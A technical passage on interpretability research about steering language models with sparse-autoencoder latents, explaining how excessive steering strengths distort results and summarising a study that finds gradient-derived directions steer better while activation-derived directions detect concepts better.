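Many steering experiments use strengths that a latent never reaches on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues set their transit infrastructure latent to five times its maximum, and the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

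Such a large change affects more than one feature. Suppose a latent's highest natural strength is 4, and the rest of the activation vector is at right angles to it and has length 10. At strength 4, the whole vector has length 10.8, so when it is normalised to length one, the rest has length 0.93. At strength 20, the whole vector has length 22.4, and the rest has length only 0.45 after normalisation. The next block then receives a strong signal for transit and less than half the usual signal for everything else, including the user's question. If the output changes, some of the change may come from the weaker signal for everything else.

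Strong steering can also hide a threshold. If the model uses a latent only as on or off, setting it to 20 on a text where it was zero will have the same large effect as setting it to 2, so a large effect at 20 isn't evidence of gradation. Scaling up a latent that is already active, as in the toy transformer, largely avoids this problem.

Ronge and colleagues describe their coefficient both as a multiple of the latent's normal output and as a multiplier on its direction. These are different quantities, so it's hard to tell whether a coefficient of 2 is within the natural range. They also discuss an earlier Anthropic study of 29 latents, in which coefficients between −5 and 5 barely affected the model's score on a general knowledge test. As they point out, this shows that steering did little harm, but a latent that did nothing would give the same result.

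### Detecting a concept and changing it

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, suggest that a feature's strength can fail to match the effect of steering with it because the best direction for recognising a concept may not be the best one for changing the output. They built a direction for each concept, chosen in advance, using pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "he" and "she" in the same sentence.

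One kind of direction was the average difference between the model's activation vectors for the two words. Another kind came from gradients, which measure how small changes in the activation vector or the model's weights would affect the prediction of each word. The study compared several such methods with single latents from public SAEs, on 15 tasks and ten models with up to 9 billion parameters.

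They limited the strength of each intervention so that the model's general predictions stayed nearly as good as before. Specifically, $1/(1 + \text{loss})$ had to stay above 99% of its original value, so a loss of 3 could rise only to about 3.04. This prevents a method from scoring well by overwhelming the rest of the vector.

Directions from activation values were best at detecting concepts, while those from gradients were best at changing the output. For simple averages, using activation gradients instead of activation values roughly doubled the effect, although both methods add a vector at the same place in the model. SAE latents had the smallest average effect, changing the probability of the target word by about 5 percentage points, or 7.5 when Drechsel and Herbold selected latents from the position just before that word.

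Position explains only part of the gap. The model's vector can distinguish "he" from "she" only after the word appears, while an intervention has to act before the model predicts it. The gap remained large even after correcting for this. The measurements also covered only the next word, and effects over a longer text could differ.

This result weakens the usual inferences from both successful and failed steering. A latent's strength may track its concept accurately even if the latent steers poorly, because its decoder direction might be a bad one to push along. A direction can also steer well without its natural strength measuring anything. The gradient offers a more direct check, because the slope $g \cdot d_i$ at a token's own activation vector shows whether a slightly higher or lower strength would change the prediction there. A slope near zero at both 1.6 and 2.6 would suggest that the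 model isn't using small differences around either strength, although the difference between 1.6 and 2.6 could still matter if there is a threshold between them.
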